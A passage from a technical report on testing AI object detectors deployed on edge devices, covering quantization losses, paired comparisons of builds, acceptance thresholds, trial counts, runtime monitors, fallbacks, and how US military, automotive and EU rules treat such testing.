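The attempted repairs have had limited success. Karimov and colleagues added damaged pictures to the calibration data, which cut the largest INT8 model's loss under medium noise from 35% to 28% but lowered its clean score from 0.520 to 0.503. The change did almost nothing for the smaller models under the same noise. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues trained a small correction to the quantized model's last layer. It recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points lost to the contrast change, but only 0.4 of the 4.3 lost to one kind of noise. It also raised ResNet-50's accuracy under another kind of noise by 7.4 points, although quantization had lowered that model's accuracy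 by only 0.15 points. Some of the benefit must therefore come from the extra training. Applying the same correction to the full-precision models would show how much.

### Changing one thing at a time

Even these studies don't cover every step from demonstration to field. Hasan and Peng, for example, measured speed and energy on a Jetson, but accuracy only on a data-center GPU. To find where a particular system loses performance, a developer can test it in six steps, starting with the demonstration and ending in the field, and keep each change in place when making the next.

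| Test | What it isolates | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model on a workstation | Mistakes in the test set or scoring program | Anything about the device |
| Smaller model, same workstation and picture files | The cost of a smaller model | Effects of lower precision or a different chip |
| Compiled model on the device, same files | Quantization, conversion and the device's software | Camera faults, because the files bypass the camera |
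| Live camera in the laboratory | The lens, sensor and image signal processor | Heat, competing programs and unfamiliar scenes |
| High temperature, all other programs running | Slow and late answers | Unfamiliar scenes |
| Field trial | The remaining operating conditions | Which condition caused an error, unless someone recorded it |

Without the first test, none of the later results can be trusted. If the reference model scores 5 points below its published result on the developer's own workstation, the fault is in the testing procedure. A developer who skipped this test would blame the device for the loss.

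Running the compiled model on the device changes several things at once, so it helps to test in stages. For example, testing an FP16 build before the INT8 one separates conversion errors from rounding errors.

Two computers can read the same JPEG file and produce different pixels. *SysNoise* explains that some programs decode JPEG files with a faster, less exact calculation. Some chips decode pictures into a compact video format that stores color less precisely than brightness, so converting the result to red, green and blue doesn't restore exactly the same values. These mismatches, together with differences in resizing, precision and a few of the model's operations, lowered classification accuracy by up to 10 points and detection mAP by up to 10.7 points. To separate the effect of decoding from that of the model, the developer can first test the device with finished pixel values copied from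 the workstation, then repeat the test with the original files.

The simplest way to test the camera in the laboratory is to photograph the test pictures on a screen, as in the five-phone experiment, and reuse their labels. But a screen is flat and produces its own light, so this test can't reveal problems with focus at different distances or with glare. Photographing real objects can, but someone has to label the new pictures.

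The device should save every frame it processes from this point on so that the developer can run the frames through the reference model on a workstation. If the reference model also misses an object, a better model of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped, and the cause is more likely to be the picture or the scene. If only the device misses it, the cause is probably the smaller model or its conversion. If a small drone can't store every frame, saving a random sample is better than saving only the frames with alarms, because an object the detector misses doesn't raise an alarm.

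Heat and load mostly affect timing, so this test should measure streaming accuracy and the total time from the camera to the final answer. In Hasan and Peng's measurements on the Jetson, preparing the picture on the CPU took longer than running the model for most of the counters, so timing only the model would have missed most of the delay. Replaying saved frames on the hot, busy device also shows whether any answers have changed, which would suggest a fault or skipped frames.

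In the field, the developer has to record light, weather, temperature, distance and angle along with the pictures. A week-long trial in June yields one score for that week's conditions. If the system does worse than in the laboratory and nobody noted that half the flights were at dusk, the developer can't tell whether the light caused the drop.

The differences between successive tests add up to the whole gap, provided the developer keeps the same scoring rule. Each difference is the loss from one change when all the earlier changes are already in place, as in the table of two routes. Testing every combination of the five changes would take 32 tests, which is rarely practical when some of them involve flying. Testing only the pairs that are likely to interact takes fewer tests. For example, the reference model and the compiled model can both be run on noisy or dark pictures at a desk before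 any field trial.

### Comparing answers picture by picture

Suppose two builds of a classifier each label the same 1,000 pictures.

| Result | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Same label, correct | 735 |
| Same label, wrong | 226 |
| Only the first build correct | 15 |
| Only the second build correct | 15 |
| Both wrong, with different labels | 9 |

Both builds are right on 750 pictures, so their accuracy is exactly 75.0%. Yet they gave different answers for 39 pictures. (The numbers are made up, except that 39 is also how many labels differed between the GPU and CPU of Shin's Jetson.)

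Comparing builds picture by picture makes small losses easier to detect. If the developer tested each build on its own random sample of n pictures, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be

√(2p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the accuracy. For p = 0.75 and n = 1,000, that is 1.9 percentage points, so a difference of less than about 4 points could be luck. When both builds run on the same pictures, those that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Only the a pictures that the first build alone gets right and the b that the second alone gets right still matter, and the standard error is about

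√(a + b)/n.

Here that is √30/1,000, or 0.55 points, so a difference of just over 1 point would be suspicious. Separate samples would need 12,500 pictures each to be equally precise.

Applying this to Shin's real figures casts some doubt on the conclusion that the changed labels cancel out. The Jetson's GPU scored 1.2 points higher than its CPU. If the scores came from separate samples, that difference could easily be due to chance. But if both come from the same 1,000 pictures, the GPU was right on 12 more of them, and at most 39 pictures can have contributed to the difference. The standard error is then at most about 0.6 points, or about half the difference. The GPU build may be slightly more accurate, but the evidence is borderline.

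The developer also gets a list of the 39 pictures to inspect. The differences may not matter if the pictures are scattered among similar breeds of dog, but they do matter if most of the pictures show people at dusk. With a detector, the developer has to match the boxes by category and overlap before comparing them.

Counting how often two builds disagree doesn't require labels, so a developer can run both on thousands of unlabeled frames from the field and pay someone to label only the frames where their answers differ. This comparison won't reveal objects that both builds missed. It also works only with saved frames, because a drone can't fly past the same truck twice in identical light.

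Before comparing two builds, it makes sense to run one of them twice on the same files. Comparing the builds can't reveal a difference smaller than the one between these two runs. In one of Shin's CPU experiments, 30 repeated runs gave identical results, but other chips and software may be less consistent.

### Errors in the measurement itself

Shin found that the choice of test pictures could distort results far more than quantization did. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, eight versions of the models scored on average 9.8 points higher than on the full set of 50,000. Chance rarely moves a score by more than about 3 points in a random sample of that size, so the sample was probably easier than the full set. The excess ranged from 8.4 to 10.4 points, so subtracting a constant wouldn't have corrected it and could have left the models in the wrong order.

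The small set also gave the wrong sign for three of the measured effects of quantization, making a loss look like a gain or the reverse. These errors are less surprising given how small the effects can be. In one of Shin's tests on the full set, quantization lowered accuracy by 0.12 percentage points, or about one picture in 1,000.

In the same test, changing how the pictures were resized lowered accuracy by 1.07 points, about nine times as much as quantization did. One program squashed the whole picture into a square, and the other scaled it and cropped it to the middle. If a developer used one method on the workstation and the other on the device, the comparison would show a loss of roughly 1.2 points, and the developer would blame quantization even though nearly all of the loss came from resizing. *MLModelScope* (2020), which describes a platform for testing models, reports larger effects.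 Omitting the cropping step changed accuracy by between 1.45 and 7.5 points, depending on the model.

Labels can also be wrong. If a tester crops a crowd picture or covers part of it with a railing, the original count includes people who are no longer visible, and a model that correctly ignores them would lose points. Hasan and Peng removed the hidden people from the count for the seven kinds of damage that had this effect. The damage typically hid about 9% of the people, but the most extreme crop removed 80%. The same problem arises when a developer tests a camera with a narrower view than the one that took the original pictures.

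Testing accuracy repeatedly is slow, so some developers instead measure how much rounding error quantization adds to each layer's output, then keep the layers with the most error in higher precision. Shin compared this measure with the actual change in accuracy for 21 layers, using all 50,000 pictures, and found almost no relation between the two rankings (a correlation of −0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). On that model, choosing layers by rounding error would have been about as good as choosing at random.

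## Planning tests for safety-relevant use

The decision to let people rely on an onboard system because it passed its tests depends on at least five assumptions. A test plan has to include evidence for each of them.

| Premise | What the plan must contain |
|---|---|
| The tested system is the one people will use | The exact deployed build, including software versions, board revision and camera settings |
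| The test conditions represent those in use | A list of operating conditions, how often each occurs, and a separate result for each |
| The score reflects harm | Limits on misses and false alarms, based on their consequences |
| There were enough trials | A number of independent trials and a number of permitted failures, both fixed in advance |
| Nothing relevant has changed since | Monitoring in use, and a list of changes that require a new test |

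The measurement sequence in the previous section shows how well the deployed build performs. The plan also has to set the minimum acceptable performance before anyone sees the results.

The US Air Force does this in a master plan that sets thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision points. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF [Department of the Air Force] AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that the service traditionally tests a system's engineering, then its usefulness in realistic missions, and then clears it for use. The National Academies conclude that this process fails for AI. They consider it certain that models will meet conditions missing from their training data, so testing has to continue after approval.

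*Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* proposes four checkpoints that a device must pass in order. First, the board has to start reliably and recover from failures. Next, the camera and other inputs have to work with representative data. The model then has to run on the intended accelerator, and a silent switch to the CPU counts as a defect. Finally, the device has to survive long runs, power cuts and software update rollbacks. The proposal comes from one vendor engineer and includes no measurements of how many faults each checkpoint catches.

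### Acceptance thresholds

Suppose a drone flies over a quarry before each blast, and its onboard detector looks for people in the danger area. If it misses someone, that person may die. If it raises a false alarm, the crew loses 20 minutes. (All the quarry figures are made up.)

How good the drone has to be depends on what it replaces. If the crew now uses a human spotter who misses 5% of the people in the area, the drone should miss no more than 5%. If the crew already uses a drone that misses 3%, a new one that misses 5% isn't good enough. If nobody checks the area now, a drone that misses 20% could still save lives, as long as the crew doesn't start skipping other precautions, such as sounding the siren.

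These are percentages of people rather than images. A person in the area appears in hundreds of frames, and the drone only has to raise the alarm before the blast. Neither mAP nor accuracy measures whether it does, so the tester has to count the flights that end with someone undetected.

Let p be the share of flights with a person in the area, m the share of those people the drone misses, and f the share of the other flights on which it raises a false alarm. Then

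average harm per flight = p × m × (harm of a miss) + (1 − p) × f × (harm of a false alarm).

Suppose someone is in the area before one blast in 500. At one confidence threshold, the detector misses 4% of people and raises false alarms on 10% of empty flights. At a lower threshold, it misses 2% and raises false alarms on 30%. Over 10,000 blasts, the lower threshold prevents 0.4 misses on average and adds about 2,000 false alarms. That is roughly 5,000 extra false alarms, or 1,700 hours of delay, for each miss it prevents.

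The owner has to decide whether that is worth it, considering false alarms as well as delay. With the lower threshold, the crew would see about 150 false alarms for every real one, compared with about 50 before. If the crew stops taking alarms seriously, it could lose the whole benefit.

Some missed detections are also worse than others. *RAMS* (2026), a paper on switching between detectors on small computers, points out that latency figures don't capture the consequences of missing a pedestrian 10 meters away. A carmaker could therefore set a stricter limit on missed pedestrians within braking distance than on those farther away.

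### Mixed conditions and operating limits

The drone and the spotter both do worse in bad weather:

| Conditions | Share of blasts | People the drone misses | People the spotter misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 2% | 3% |
| Rain | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| Dust | 5% | 40% | 28% |

If people enter the area equally often in all conditions, the drone's overall miss rate is

0.80 × 2% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 1.6% + 1.5% + 2.0% = 5.1%.

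That is just over the 5% limit. Dust occurs at 5% of blasts but causes 39% of the misses. If the crew never uses the drone in dust, its miss rate falls to (1.6% + 1.5%) / 0.95, or about 3.3%. A rule against using the drone in dust is an operating limit. Engineers call the full set of conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain.

The drone's 3.3% miss rate over clear and rainy blasts together meets the limit and is lower than the spotter's 3.8%, but the spotter does better in rain alone. The crew would do best to use the drone in clear weather and the spotter the rest of the time, which gives an overall miss rate of 4.2%. A tester therefore has to compare the drone with the alternative in each condition, not just on average.

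Separate results also let an owner estimate how often the drone would miss people at a new site. At a quarry with 60% clear weather, 10% rain and 30% dust, the same drone would miss 14.2% of people. An owner who knew only the 5.1% figure couldn't calculate this.

Someone must be able to tell when the system is outside its limits. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) set limits for a detector that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The aircraft must be within about 3 nautical miles of the runway and within certain angles, with the runway fully visible, in clear daylight. Their software could check only the aircraft's position and orientation, because their data had no weather information. They found that 36% of their training pictures were outside these limits and removed them.

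For the quarry, "visibility of at least 200 meters" is a better limit than the vague "no dust" because the crew can check it against a marker post. The tester should then fly when visibility is just over 200 meters, since flights on clear days provide little evidence of performance near the limit.

### How many trials are enough

If a system's true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nq) when q is small. This chance is 5% when nq is about 3. So the 95% upper limit of about 3/n, given earlier for false alarms, applies to any kind of failure.

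Therefore, 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. Supporting a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure.

By the same rule, 60 flights without a miss support the claim that the miss rate is below 5%. But a drone that misses 2% of people, well within that limit, would pass this test only 30% of the time. If the test instead used 290 flights and allowed up to 8 misses, that drone would pass 87% of the time, and a drone that misses 5% of people would still have less than a 1 in 20 chance of passing.

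These calculations hold only if the tester fixes the number of trials and permitted misses beforehand. If developers can keep adjusting a detector and retesting it, it will eventually pass by chance. *From Sensors to Silicon* (2026), which sets out a test protocol for self-repairing edge devices, requires developers to freeze all thresholds before the final test on data they have set aside.

Only flights with a person in the area count towards the 290. Someone is in the area before one blast in 500, so waiting for this to happen by chance would take 145,000 blasts. The tester therefore has to place volunteers or dummies in the area on days without explosives.

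Nobody can stage fatal road crashes in this way. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the 3/n rule requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

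Tests need fewer miles if they count events that are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, suggested counting crashes. He estimated that 100 cars could drive the necessary million miles in a year. He argued that fewer crashes should also mean fewer deaths, because driverless cars would still have seat belts and airbags. Kalra and Paddock likewise found that a few million miles could be enough for crashes and injuries. Fortune (2016) reported Paddock's statement that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety. This holds for deaths but is too broad as a claim about safety in general.

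Bishop's proposal has two weaknesses. At the crash rates in the RAND report, human drivers would have about two to four crashes in a million miles, so a car that is only as good as they are would usually fail a test that allows no crashes. Crash counts also predict deaths only if driverless cars have the same mix of minor and severe crashes as human drivers. A car that never has minor crashes but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian while driving at 50 mph would have a low crash rate but a high death rate.

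### Trials that resemble each other

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials. A ten-minute flight at 30 pictures a second produces 18,000 pictures, but they all show the same place and people in the same light. *From Sensors to Silicon* therefore counts independent episodes instead of repeated measurements of the same event.

If n trials come in groups of k, and r is the correlation between outcomes within a group, they are worth about

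n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent trials. Dario and colleagues tested their runway detector on 2,212 pictures, but these show only 79 runways, with about 28 pictures of each. If the correlation were 0.5, the pictures would be worth about 150 independent trials, and if it were 1, only 79. A detector that made no mistakes on any of them could claim an error rate below 0.14% if the pictures were independent, but only below 3.8% if each runway counted as a single trial.

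Because pictures of the same runway are similar, the team put all the development pictures of each runway into either the training set or the validation set. Otherwise, the detector would have been trained on near-copies of the pictures used to check it.

The quarry trials could also be too similar to one another. If one volunteer in an orange jacket takes part in all 290 flights, the result may not apply to a worker in gray.

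### Covering combinations of conditions

Testers can't try every combination of conditions. With four factors and three values for each, there are already 81 combinations. A combinatorial design chooses a small set of tests that includes every pair of values at least once. Nine are enough here:

| Test | Light | Clothing | Person's position | Flying height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sun | Dark | In the open | 30 m |
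| 2 | Sun | White | Beside a vehicle | 60 m |
| 3 | Sun | Reflective | Partly hidden | 90 m |
| 4 | Overcast | Dark | Beside a vehicle | 90 m |
| 5 | Overcast | White | Partly hidden | 30 m |
| 6 | Overcast | Reflective | In the open | 60 m |
| 7 | Dusk | Dark | Partly hidden | 60 m |
| 8 | Dusk | White | In the open | 90 m |
| 9 | Dusk | Reflective | Beside a vehicle | 30 m |

Test 9 will reveal the problem if the detector always fails on reflective clothing at dusk, but none of the nine tests will if it fails only on dark clothing at dusk beside a vehicle. The table includes only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values. Covering all of them would take at least 27 tests.

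One flight per row also can't measure a failure rate. If the drone misses one person in five in the conditions of test 7, a single flight will probably go well. Flying each row 32 times gives 288 flights, about as many as the acceptance test needs. The tester then has to weight the results by how often each condition occurs, because a third of the flights in this design are at dusk, even if the quarry rarely blasts then.

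The design also can't include a factor nobody thought of. In the IIHS braking tests, reflective strips on clothing caused two of the three cars to fail. A tester who hadn't listed clothing as a factor would have missed this, no matter how they combined the other factors.

### Simulation and staged release

A simulator can show the detector thousands of people in dust at dusk, including scenes that would be dangerous to stage. The National Academies recommend artificial data for situations where real data are scarce or hard to collect. But simulated scenes contain only what their designers put in, and they usually bypass the real lens and sensor.

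A detector's scores on artificial pictures may not predict how well it works on real ones. Dario and colleagues trained their runway detector on artificial pictures and left the real footage out of their test because the detector would have needed adapting to it, so their scores don't show how it would perform on a real approach.

A tester can check a simulator by recreating some real flights in it. If the drone misses 10% of people in real rain but 2% in simulated rain, the simulated rain is too easy, and running more simulations won't correct that.

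In a staged release, people start using the system before the evidence is complete, but with limits on the harm it can do. The drone might first fly while the spotter still makes every decision. It could then replace the spotter in clear weather at one quarry, and later at others. The plan must specify which results allow the next stage and which end the release.

The first stage also produces useful data. According to the National Academies, some self-driving systems record the moments when the AI and the driver disagree, so they don't have to store everything. This method doesn't record cases where both miss the same person. Small stages can't rule out rare failures, since 100 flights without a problem are compatible with a failure rate of 3%. A spotter who sees the drone get it right every day may also stop looking carefully.

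### Detecting untested conditions

After approval, the device needs a way to detect conditions that its test didn't cover. As *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) explains, methods that judge each picture separately can respond within milliseconds but tend to be only modestly accurate. Methods that compare a batch of recent pictures with familiar ones can work well but must collect the batch first. A drone collects 300 pictures in ten seconds, while a satellite that takes one a minute needs five hours.

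In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) tested a monitor on a small programmable chip. For each picture, the monitor checks eight numbers, including the picture's average brightness, the largest activation in one layer and the model's confidence. It flags the picture if any number is outside its usual range for the predicted category. The team set the ranges so that the monitor would flag about 1% of normal pictures.

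| Input | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Normal pictures of animals and vehicles | 1.0% |
| House numbers, which the model had never seen | 13.6% |
| Heavy snow | 4.1% |
| Heavy fog | 15.3% |
| Severely altered contrast | 76.2% |
| Normal pictures, but with damage to the model that cut accuracy by about 50 points or more | 66.5–100% |

The monitor reliably detects serious damage to models with floating-point weights but misses most bad weather. Random bit flips barely affected the 8-bit version of the model, so the team had too few harmful cases to test the monitor on it. The monitor itself takes up only 7% of the chip's logic and produces a result within two clock cycles, though in this prototype an ordinary processor calculates the eight numbers first.

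Combining several pictures helps when a problem lasts. If the monitor flags each picture independently with probability p, the chance that it flags at least two of three successive pictures is

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

The two-of-three rule has a 0.03% chance of triggering an alarm with normal pictures and a 6.3% chance in heavy fog. Fog is therefore about 200 times as likely as normal weather to trigger this alarm, compared with 15 times for a single flag. At 30 pictures a second, though, the rule would produce a false alarm about every 100 seconds. Requiring four flags in six pictures reduces that to about one every 85 hours. Successive pictures in a video aren't independent, so real false alarms would cluster. Sateesan and Dushku recommend checking the rule on recordings in their original order.

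Microcontrollers have enough memory for only the simplest monitors. *TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that combines the model's confidence with how much its outputs have changed over the last few inputs. Several heavier methods ran out of memory on the smaller of the two chips tested. TCUQ's average precision in detecting drops in accuracy was at most 0.86, reached with severely damaged inputs.

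The device declines to answer when the risk score is high, but the user limits how often it may do so. The threshold for declining also adapts to the scores the device has already seen. If fog lasts for hours, the threshold can rise until the device answers most foggy pictures again.

Adding more monitors doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Dario and colleagues combined three for their runway detector, a small YOLO model. One checked the aircraft's position and orientation, another checked simple picture properties such as brightness, and the third checked values inside the detector. Without monitors, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of pictures. With all three, the system gave wrong answers on 10.5% of all pictures but rejected correct results on another 31.1%, or about 39% of the pictures the detector had got right.

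The system therefore answered on only 59% of the pictures, and about 18% of those answers were wrong. Rejecting the same number of pictures at random would have left wrong answers on 12% of all pictures, so most of the reduction in wrong answers came from answering less often. Some of these rejections are intentional, since a system should reject pictures outside its operating limits even if it would have got them right. But Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors leave the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

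Checking for unsuitable pictures is much easier when the suitable ones all look alike. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical AI company VUNO, describes a check on whether a picture shows the back of an eye. On more than 60,000 pictures, a simple, fast method was at least 99.9% accurate, as good as a neural network. These photographs are standardized, but a drone's pictures vary so much that an unusual one is often harmless.

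### Safe fallbacks

Detecting a problem helps only if the system can then do something safe. At the quarry this is easy because the crew can postpone the blast. A car at 100 km/h can't simply stop in its lane, and a driver who takes over needs time to understand what is happening. The monitor therefore must raise the alarm early enough for the fallback to work.

The fallback also has to work in the conditions that trigger it. A second detector that uses the same camera won't help if there is dust on the lens. Switching to a smaller model, as in *RAMS*, can restore speed when the computer is overloaded, but usually makes detection worse. The switching rules in *RAMS* can use the apparent size of a detected object as a rough sign of its distance, but they can't respond to a nearby pedestrian whom the detector has missed. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* recommends a slower but stable mode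 over letting the system alternate silently between two processors.

If a fallback runs often, it needs its own acceptance test. In the runway experiment, the system would have handed over to the pilot or a backup system on 41% of pictures.

### Records and retesting

To learn from failures, the operator needs a log of the camera's images and the model's outputs. The log should also include the software version, dropped frames, overheating and every switch to another processor. The National Academies warn that many commercial tools for collecting such data and updating models rely on a constant fast connection, which military units in the field often lack. These units may need computers and trained staff on site to retrain and retest models.

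Changes to the deployed build can undermine the original test:

| Change | What it can affect | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler, runtime or driver | Answers and speed | Old and new builds on the same saved frames, plus timing under load |
| Chip or board | Answers, speed and heat | The same, plus a long run at high temperature |
| Camera, lens or camera software | Every picture | New pictures, including the most difficult permitted conditions |
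| Retrained model | Any answer | All conditions, including those the old model passed |
| New site or season | The mixture of conditions | A field trial in the new conditions |

Comparing two builds on the same saved frames can make a full retest unnecessary. If a new compiler changes the answers on 3 of 30,000 frames, the error rate on the full set can't have risen by more than 1 in 10,000, so the evidence from the original test largely carries over. If 4% of the answers change, the tester has to find out how many got worse.

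Small changes can also make a confidence threshold wrong. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* warns that developers who tune an application before measuring how the board and camera behave will have to revisit its thresholds with every new board revision, driver or firmware. It cites research that found embedded devices can stay in use for more than five years, long enough for many updates. An automatic comparison on saved frames makes it practical to check each update, and the operator should keep the old build in case the new one fails.

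### When testing delays a better system

Critics can object that all this testing keeps better systems out of use while people rely on worse ones. This objection is serious for cars, because about 32,000 people a year were dying on American roads when Kalra and Paddock wrote. They cite an estimate that human error causes more than 90% of crashes. A rule requiring 275 million miles without a death could have kept a safer car off the road for years.

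The strength of the objection depends on how sure people are that the new system is better. Suppose 1,000 quarries each carry out 500 blasts a year, and 1,000 people in total enter the danger areas. Spotters miss 50 of them. Using the drone in clear weather would reduce that to 42, so delaying it by a year would mean 8 more misses. But if the untested drone misses 20% of people in clear weather, using it for a year would raise the total to 186, which is 136 more than with spotters alone. Skipping a year of testing would be worthwhile only if the owners were at least about 94% sure that the drone was better.

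Many of these tests are short, which lowers their cost. A few dozen labeled pictures are enough to expose a collapse like the one on Shin's Qualcomm chip. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* adds that early checks seem slow but find faults while they are still easy to trace. This claim is plausible, but the paper gives no figures on how long projects take with and without early checks.

The objection is strongest when a system can help a lot and do little harm. For example, an early release may be justified for a system that only warns a driver, who still watches the road. When no feasible test can answer the safety question, as with road deaths, Kalra and Paddock call for new test methods and for rules that adapt as evidence accumulates. A staged release is based on the same reasoning.

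Onboard AI should not be used where an error can kill someone before anyone can intervene, unless tests on the deployed build support the required error rate. Miller and Lohn concluded in 2023 that open-source detectors were not accurate, reliable or robust enough for critical tasks such as automatic targeting, even after further training for the task. The best detector scores have since risen, but an adversary can still change how a target looks, and false alarms can outnumber real targets when targets are rare.

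It should also not be used where the existing method does better, or where the device can leave its tested conditions without anyone noticing and has no safe fallback. At the quarry, the crew should ground the drone when there is dust and send the spotter instead. If the spotter can't see the whole area either, the crew must delay the blast.

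## What existing test rules require

A developer can often skip much of such a test plan without breaking any rule. Existing rules differ on whether the developer must test the deployed build, use the hardware that will run it, test in realistic conditions, state a threshold beforehand, or retest after changes.

The table compares two US military rules, two international standards for road vehicles, the ratings of Euro NCAP (a European program that gives new cars up to five stars for safety), a proposal from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and the EU's AI Act. It also includes MLPerf, a set of industry speed benchmarks, because a buyer could easily mistake a good MLPerf result for a passed safety test.

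| Rules | Binding? | Deployed build | Target hardware | Realistic conditions | Threshold | Retest after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive on autonomous weapons (2023) | Yes, inside the Defense Department | As part of the weapon | As part of the weapon | Yes, with enemy countermeasures | No number | Yes |
| US manual on testing military AI (2024) | Yes, inside the Defense Department | Testers must "consider" compression and conversion | One of several options | Yes | Each program sets its own | Yes, when the program's own triggers apply |
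| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | No, unless a law or contract requires them | Manufacturer justifies its method | Manufacturer justifies its method | Yes | Manufacturer sets and justifies it | Yes |
| Euro NCAP (2026) | No | Yes, in a production car | Yes | On a track, with some variation | Yes, in points | Not for every software update |
| EASA proposal (2025) | No, a draft | Yes | Yes, or the applicant justifies the differences | Yes | Depends on how severe a failure would be | Yes |
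| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 | The system as sold | Provider must describe it, with no explicit duty to test on it | Optional | Provider sets it beforehand | After a substantial modification |
| MLPerf | No | The benchmark's model, not the buyer's | Yes | No | Yes, a minimum accuracy | No |

Only Euro NCAP and MLPerf have numerical pass marks that apply to every entrant, and both are voluntary. The binding rules leave the choice of pass marks to the developer or to the officials who run the program.

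### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09, applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It does not cover unarmed drones.

The military must test these weapons realistically, both during development and in the conditions of actual use. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. A random sample of field pictures wouldn't be enough, because it would contain none of the paint patterns that an enemy might search for to fool the weapon.

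An earlier version of the directive required the tests to "ensure" this. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) called the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no finite number of trials can ensure that a weapon will work.

The directive doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient. It assigns one under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It also calls for a standard "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended attack and for reducing such attacks to "acceptable levels". A contractor can't calculate from these terms how many trials to run or how many failures to allow.

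Any change to the weapon after its first operational test requires further testing to check that critical safety features haven't been weakened. If the algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from those already approved, senior officials must also approve the weapon again. A new compiler can change the model's answers, but it would probably require only the ordinary retest because the algorithm stays the same.

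Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the approval when there is an urgent military need. Exempt and waived weapons must still be tested, but no senior official has to verify the results before the weapons go into use.

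These requirements may have changed since. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, President Trump issued a memorandum on June 5, 2026, that gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews of it. The 90 days ended in early September.

### The Pentagon's manual on testing AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers AI in military systems whether or not they carry weapons. It focuses on models trained on labeled examples, such as detectors, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning. It therefore does not cover a language model that answers questions about a drone's mission.

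Its most relevant clause for onboard AI allows testers to run the model on the planned operational hardware and software, on a planned mixture of live and simulated equipment, or in "another operational environment". Testers must also consider the effects of compressing or converting the model, "if applicable".

The manual recognizes that the deployed build can differ from the trained model, but "consider" is a weak requirement. A team could run the original FP32 model in a simulator, write a paragraph about the likely effects of quantization and claim to have complied. That team would miss a silent failure like the one on Shin's Qualcomm chip.

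For major weapons, operational testing should catch such a failure later. US law defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions, which normally means using the real weapon with its real chip. But a fault is harder to fix at that stage, and a poor field result doesn't show whether the chip, the camera or the weather caused it.

The manual's rules are much stricter for test data, which must be divided into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers so that both sides can score the model the same way. The testers keep the fourth to themselves, and it must include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs as well as normal ones. Because developers can't tune a model to pictures they have never seen, the fourth set protects the final score from the kind of inflation that Recht and colleagues looked for in ImageNet.

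The fourth set must have no item in common with the others, but this still leaves one loophole, because two photographs of the same runway taken a second apart count as different items. Dario and colleagues used a stricter rule and kept all the development pictures of each runway in one set.

The Department of Defense manual also lists differential testing as an example of current science but doesn't require it. In differential testing, testers give several versions of a program the same inputs and treat any disagreement as a sign of a fault. Comparing the reference model with the deployed build picture by picture is a test of this kind. The manual does tell test organizations to seek contract terms that give them the model's design and trained parameters, which they need for such a comparison.

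The manual requires testers to evaluate response time, among other measures. It doesn't require them to include the slowest response times or to time responses at high temperature, so an average measured on a cool, idle device could satisfy it.

Each program sets its own performance requirements and must decide in advance which changes after fielding, such as a new sensor or a different threat, will trigger a new test. Testers must support ways to detect gradual changes in the incoming data and to return the system to an earlier version or a safer mode if it performs badly.

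The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is advisory. Manuals are mandatory, while guidebooks explain how to carry out the work, according to CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center. The guidebook says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change a model's output. Developers also change their systems so often that a test result may not apply to the next version.

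The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development and writing testable requirements. It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program has a certain property. An engineer might prove, for example, that no change of up to 1% in any pixel can alter a model's label for a particular picture. Such proofs get much harder as models grow, and they do not cover a picture that fog has changed completely.

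### Who carries out the military tests

In 2023 the Air Force had few people who could have applied such rules. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the service's AI testing relied largely on "ad hoc and bespoke" procedures. The service had no force-wide group of AI experts, and its lack of formal guidance made it hard for the committee even to assess current methods. The committee also said that it is fundamentally difficult to know which requirements to test an AI system against.

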